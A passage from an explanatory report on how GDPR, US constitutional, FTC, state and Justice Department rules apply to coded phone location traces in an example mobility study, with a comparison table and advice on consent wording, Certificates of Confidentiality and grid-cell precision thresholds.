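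Organisations may not sell or license such data to a recipient covered by the rule. They must meet federal security requirements before giving it to a covered employee or contractor. If they sell or license it to someone in another foreign country, the contract must forbid reselling it to a covered recipient. The rule exempts work under federal grants and contracts, which would include many university studies.

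### What the example study would have to do

The rules give codes very different weight, and none of them depends on whether the phone uploads its positions live or at night.

| Rule | Does a code take the data outside the rule? | What else matters |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Only for someone who can't reasonably identify anyone | The means and information each holder has |
| Fourth Amendment | Probably not | Whether the government obtains phone location records |
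| FTC orders on Gravy and Mobilewalla | No | Sensitive places, sale and consent |
| The five state laws | Usually not | Precision, consent and, in some states, sale |
| Justice Department rule | No | Precision, number of devices and who gets access |

The EU's AI Act does distinguish between live and later identification, but only for biometric systems.

If the example study took place in the EU, the team would have to treat every trace as personal data from the first reading. It would need a legal basis, such as consent, and would have to tell volunteers who will receive their data, even if the recipients get only codes. Its contract with the server company would have to set out how the company may handle the traces. The team should avoid calling the data "anonymous" or "de-identified" in the consent form, because the EDPB considers such words misleading while people can still be identified.

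If the study were in the United States, the team could reduce the risk of legal demands with a Certificate of Confidentiality. The National Institutes of Health issues these automatically for the sensitive research it funds, and researchers with other funding can apply. A certificate generally prevents researchers from handing over identifiable data in legal proceedings without the volunteer's consent. It also covers data without names if there is even a very small risk that someone could work out who the people are, so it should cover exact location traces.

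The team would also have to check who wants a copy of the data, because the study's 5,000 phones put it well above the Justice Department's threshold. Unless an exemption applied, the team couldn't license the coded traces to a company in China, for example.

Rounding positions to 500-metre cells, as suggested earlier, would still leave the data covered by the American rules. Each cell places a volunteer within 354 metres of its centre, which counts as precise under both the state laws and the federal rule. Square cells would have to be more than about 750 metres wide to exceed the states' limit and more than 1.4 kilometres to exceed the federal one. With cells that large, the model would miss many of the short trips the team wanted to study.
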